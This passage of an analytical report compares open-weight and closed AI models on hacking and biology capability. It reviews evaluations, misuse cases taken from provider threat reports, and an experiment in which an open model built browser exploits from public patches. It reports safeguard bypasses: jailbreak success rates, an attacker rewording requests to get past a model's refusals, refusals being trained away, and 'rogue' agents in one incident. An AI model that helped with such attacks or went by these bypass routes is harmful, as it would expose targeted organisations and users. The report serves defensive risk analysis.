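| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All abilities tested | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
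| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Hacking tasks timed by experts | 5.7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ largely because they test different tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures, which cover other models as well, show a wider gap in hacking. A developer can also close the gap in one area by training for it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

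A model's capability also depends on how much computing it can use per attempt. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the 291-task study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Among models released since 2024, the task length that the best models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months. At that pace, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months. Some of the gain may have come from the second try itself, but attackers can also retry. A patient attacker with an older model may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than the lag suggests.

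By those same figures, GLM-5 lagged the best closed models by one doubling in task length, so it could handle tasks about half as long. Progress is sometimes more abrupt, and a few months can separate a model that fails completely at a task from one that often succeeds.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

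The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Someone who needed that ability in July could not have used Kimi K3 instead of a closed model.

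### GLM-5.3 closes much of the gap

That limit did not last long. In August, Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's results gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. CAISI's July assessment had given GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. Differences in set-up make these comparisons rough, but the jump between the two Z.ai models is large. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news site (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

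In Anthropic's own comparison, Fasano and colleagues found an even smaller gap between the two models. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and Barry's estimate of a longer lag, since a model can nearly match another at writing exploits and still trail it on a broader index.

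By August, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent. But Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, and in a separate timed test it completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, against 130 for GLM-5.3. An attacker limited to GLM-5.3 would be at a slight disadvantage in finding flaws and a considerably larger one in turning them into attacks.

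Some of these scores may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This makes success on well-known code a poor guide to how a model would perform against a company's private software. It doesn't show that open models lag further than the scores suggest, because closed models also use memorised code.

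Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

### What the safeguards stop

Testers who want to measure a closed model's full ability usually switch off its outer safeguards, such as filters on requests. CAISI did so for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The measured lag therefore shows how much more useful a closed model would be to an attacker who got past those safeguards. If the safeguards hold, an open model six months behind may be more useful to an attacker than the best closed one.

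Open models refuse some requests, but the refusals depend heavily on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI set without a plainly malicious purpose. It also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

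Other open models behaved similarly. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI easily bypassed these refusals.

Fasano and colleagues compared the safeguards of open and closed models in simulated tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that Anthropic's safeguards stop casual misuse that GLM-5.3's do not, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would try other methods. The hacker who broke into 14 companies, for example, got past Opus 4.5's safeguards by rewording his requests. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with a competitor's.

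Not all closed models have strong safeguards either. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found that some also had many general bypasses, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Someone blocked by one closed provider may therefore be able to use another closed model instead of an open one. A comparison between Claude and GLM-5.3 doesn't show how closed and open models compare in general.

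CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because people who run an open model themselves can train its refusals away. Refusals matter more for people who lack the skill to remove them, or who use the model through a host that has kept them.

Tests like these also leave out much of what a monitoring provider does. The tester sends requests and counts how many the model answers. A provider may answer the first harmful request, then notice a pattern over the following week and ban the account. The bypass rate therefore doesn't show whether a provider would catch an attacker whose first requests got through.

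### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

The British and American tests also didn't retrain the open models, although an attacker with the weights could. OpenAI tried to account for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 by modifying the model as a well-equipped attacker would. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they also gave it a web browser.

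They then compared the altered gpt-oss with closed and open models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

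Ordinary testing covers only the version a developer plans to publish, so it shows how the model behaves if nobody modifies it. OpenAI instead estimated what a skilled group could modify the model to do, and did so while it could still cancel the release. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power, so the estimate probably overstates what most of them could have achieved at the time.

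The study may understate what people could later do with the model. The weights remain available while training methods and the tools built around the model improve, so the worst case in 2027 may be more severe than it was in August 2025. The study also measured performance on tests, so it doesn't show how much the model would help a real person carry out an attack.

### Biology

The lag in hacking is weak evidence of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other abilities. One reason to expect a difference is that a model can practise hacking on a computer, where a program can check at once whether an attack worked. Much of biology requires laboratory work, which is slow and depends on materials and manual skill, so a developer can't improve a model's laboratory advice by running thousands of automatic trials, as it can with exploits.

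The evidence on current open models is thin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI scored only compliance and relevant detail and did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could score well even if following it would ruin an experiment.

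The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications. This suggests that an open model could replace a closed one for some written work, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would enable a novice to do laboratory work they couldn't do with a textbook and a search engine. Testing that would require giving some people the open model, others a safeguarded closed model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they carried out harmless laboratory procedures.

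## Which models attackers use, and whether defenders use the time

Throughout 2025 and 2026, closed providers caught state spies, extortion gangs and propagandists using their models. Many of these people worked hard to keep their access, which suggests that monitoring doesn't simply drive attackers away. There is little evidence of banned users switching to open-weight models, partly because hardly anyone can see it happen.

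### The espionage campaign of 2025

The main case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations. The group targeted about thirty worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

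People chose the targets, and Claude examined the targets' systems, tested them for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. A provider can see that pattern in its logs, even if each request looks harmless by itself.

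Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. It also improved its detection systems and published the case in November so that others could prepare. But monitoring came too late to stop the group from breaking into a few of its targets and taking private data. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no AI provider could have warned the victims.

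Chinese developers had already released capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, and the state-sponsored group could easily have run one privately. It used a monitored American service anyway, presumably because Claude was better at the work. It may also have used other models, where Anthropic couldn't see its activity.

### Many banned users try to come back

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had described one of the operation's methods in July, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the case. Others involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid.

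All the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it credits to their safeguards. But attackers also had less opportunity to use these models, because access to Mythos was restricted and Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks.

Many attackers planned for bans. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Members of the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the key's owner, who also pays for them.

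Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, also describes hackers linked to China who used tools to register accounts automatically and to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Criminals also buy access from one another, and some sellers misrepresent which model they provide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, some underground services that claim to have their own models rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Their customers may therefore be unknowingly sending requests to a company that monitors them. Anthropic also found a group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords.

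A Russian-speaking gang wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. The gang probably wouldn't have gone to that much trouble if it thought a free open-weight model would do.

In the toy calculation at the start, blocked users either gave up or switched to an open model. Many real users instead return to a closed model under another name. A ban then prevents less harm than calculated, because the user loses only some time and money, but the provider gets another chance to catch them.

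### Few cases look like displacement

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest case to displacement. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

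The user's other reports described a programme that ran open-weight models on its own machines. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing shows that either model took over the planning. The user had already sent ChatGPT a detailed draft, so officials may have finished it themselves.

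The campaign went ahead despite the refusal but achieved little, and its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts when OpenAI checked. Monitoring was more useful for gathering information than for stopping the campaign. The user's repeated requests for help with paperwork revealed a much larger effort to harass and silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI then banned the account and published its findings.

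Other attackers used several models at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was finding more and more of them. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research automated phishing, which they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the ban didn't cause the group to choose DeepSeek, because it had already done so. The group also may not have intended to run a model privately, since DeepSeek offers its models as an online service.

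Both services in the Kenya case were closed. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, and the tip led Anthropic to find and shut down a political influence operation on Claude. Providers can follow a user from one closed service to another if they share information. None of these cases shows a user losing access to a closed model and then switching to an open one.

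### What providers cannot see

That absence is weak evidence against displacement, because providers can't see the private use of open models. Suppose 90 of 100 attackers moved to private open models, and a closed provider caught five of the ten who stayed. Its report would describe five attackers, all using closed models. The report would look the same if nobody had moved and the provider had caught five of the 100.

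Providers also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only those it knew enough about to study in detail. Its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, and Anthropic does not claim they are typical.

The cases in that report end in August 2026, the month Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Most of them therefore involve attackers whose open alternatives were much weaker than those available now, and they provide little evidence of what attackers have done since.

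### Attacks with open models

The clearest confirmed use of privately run models in Anthropic's cases is surveillance. A Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a system for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs on local models at the agency's premises. Anthropic doesn't name the models, but they are very likely open-weight. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which interrupted further development, but it acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the system already in use.

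Here the closed model was used to build the system, which relies on a local model for its daily work. A ban could have protected people in Mali only if it had come before the system was finished. Anthropic moved more quickly in another case, banning a company while its platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still at the pilot stage.

There is much less public evidence of break-ins with open models. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. This is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks. The consultant also said that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in real use wasn't very good.

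Investigators can sometimes tell that AI helped write an attack but not which model. Google reported in May that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. It was highly confident that an AI model had helped them, partly because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google didn't think the model was its own Gemini, so it could have been an open model or another company's closed one. Google worked with the tool's developer and may have stopped the attack before it began.

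Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that in November Google described an attack by an AI system called exploit_agent. The system worked quickly but left obvious traces. Its name refers to the attackers' software and doesn't identify the model inside it.

It is also unknown what part open models played in the events of October 2026, which some people call "Black October". Lambert mentions critical flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and another flaw known as PHP2Shell. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers had apparently stolen billions of dollars. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months by then, so attackers could plausibly have used it. But the burst of disclosures could also have come from defenders searching their own software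 with better tools, and thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges were common long before these models existed.

### Hosts could watch, but do they?

Some users of open models rent them from a host, which can see their requests. It is also unknown how many attackers do this and how many run the models on their own machines.

The best available test of hosts' safeguards was a by-product of an experiment by Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how a team used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The team spent about $200,000 on computing. No provider refused a request or had safeguards that intervened, including Z.ai, the model's developer.

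The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, so a host might have had good reason to allow it. Apart from that description, they say, nobody could have told their actions from a real attacker's. One experiment can't show that hosts never ban anyone, and a host may have examined the requests without intervening. But a customer who spends that much on building browser attacks should be easy to notice. For some attackers, renting an open model may be almost as good as running it privately.

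### Whether defenders use the lead

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main attempt to use the time before open models catch up. Its participants used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Repairs came more slowly, at least in open-source software, where by late May projects had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them.

Chmura (2026) worried about such a gap, predicting in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unrepaired flaws. Open developers can also give defenders a head start, but Z.ai gave a much shorter one. Axios reported that selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay before its weights were released.

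Defenders also benefit from open models after their release. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, for example, but accounts differ on how much the model did. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containing the attack. Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, relay a more modest account from Reuters, in which Hugging Face used the model to analyse data from the hack. That analysis is still valuable, because a victim needs to know what an intruder accessed or changed.

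According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated. He said a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who could set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency, but most victims don't have such staff.

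Epoch AI's experiment shows how attackers can use defenders' own work. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read the code that repairs a flaw before the repaired version reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Exploiting such a flaw used to take considerable time and skill, or access to a leading closed model.

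Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. They gave it up to 48 hours to turn repairs that had not yet shipped into a web page that could take a file from any Firefox user who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and one attempt took only 12 hours. To get past the protections in the most recent versions, the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the repairs. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

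Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. But the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, cost more than $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each of six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of the same costs, though only once. The team spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in. It warns that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, so the failure is only weak evidence that Chrome is safe.

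Both browsers now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and ships with the next, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an attack has about five days to use that attack before the update ships. The attack also keeps working on the computers of people who install the update late. Finding a flaw early therefore protects users only once the fix is running on their machines, and publishing the fix too soon can put them in more danger than before. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the public release faster.
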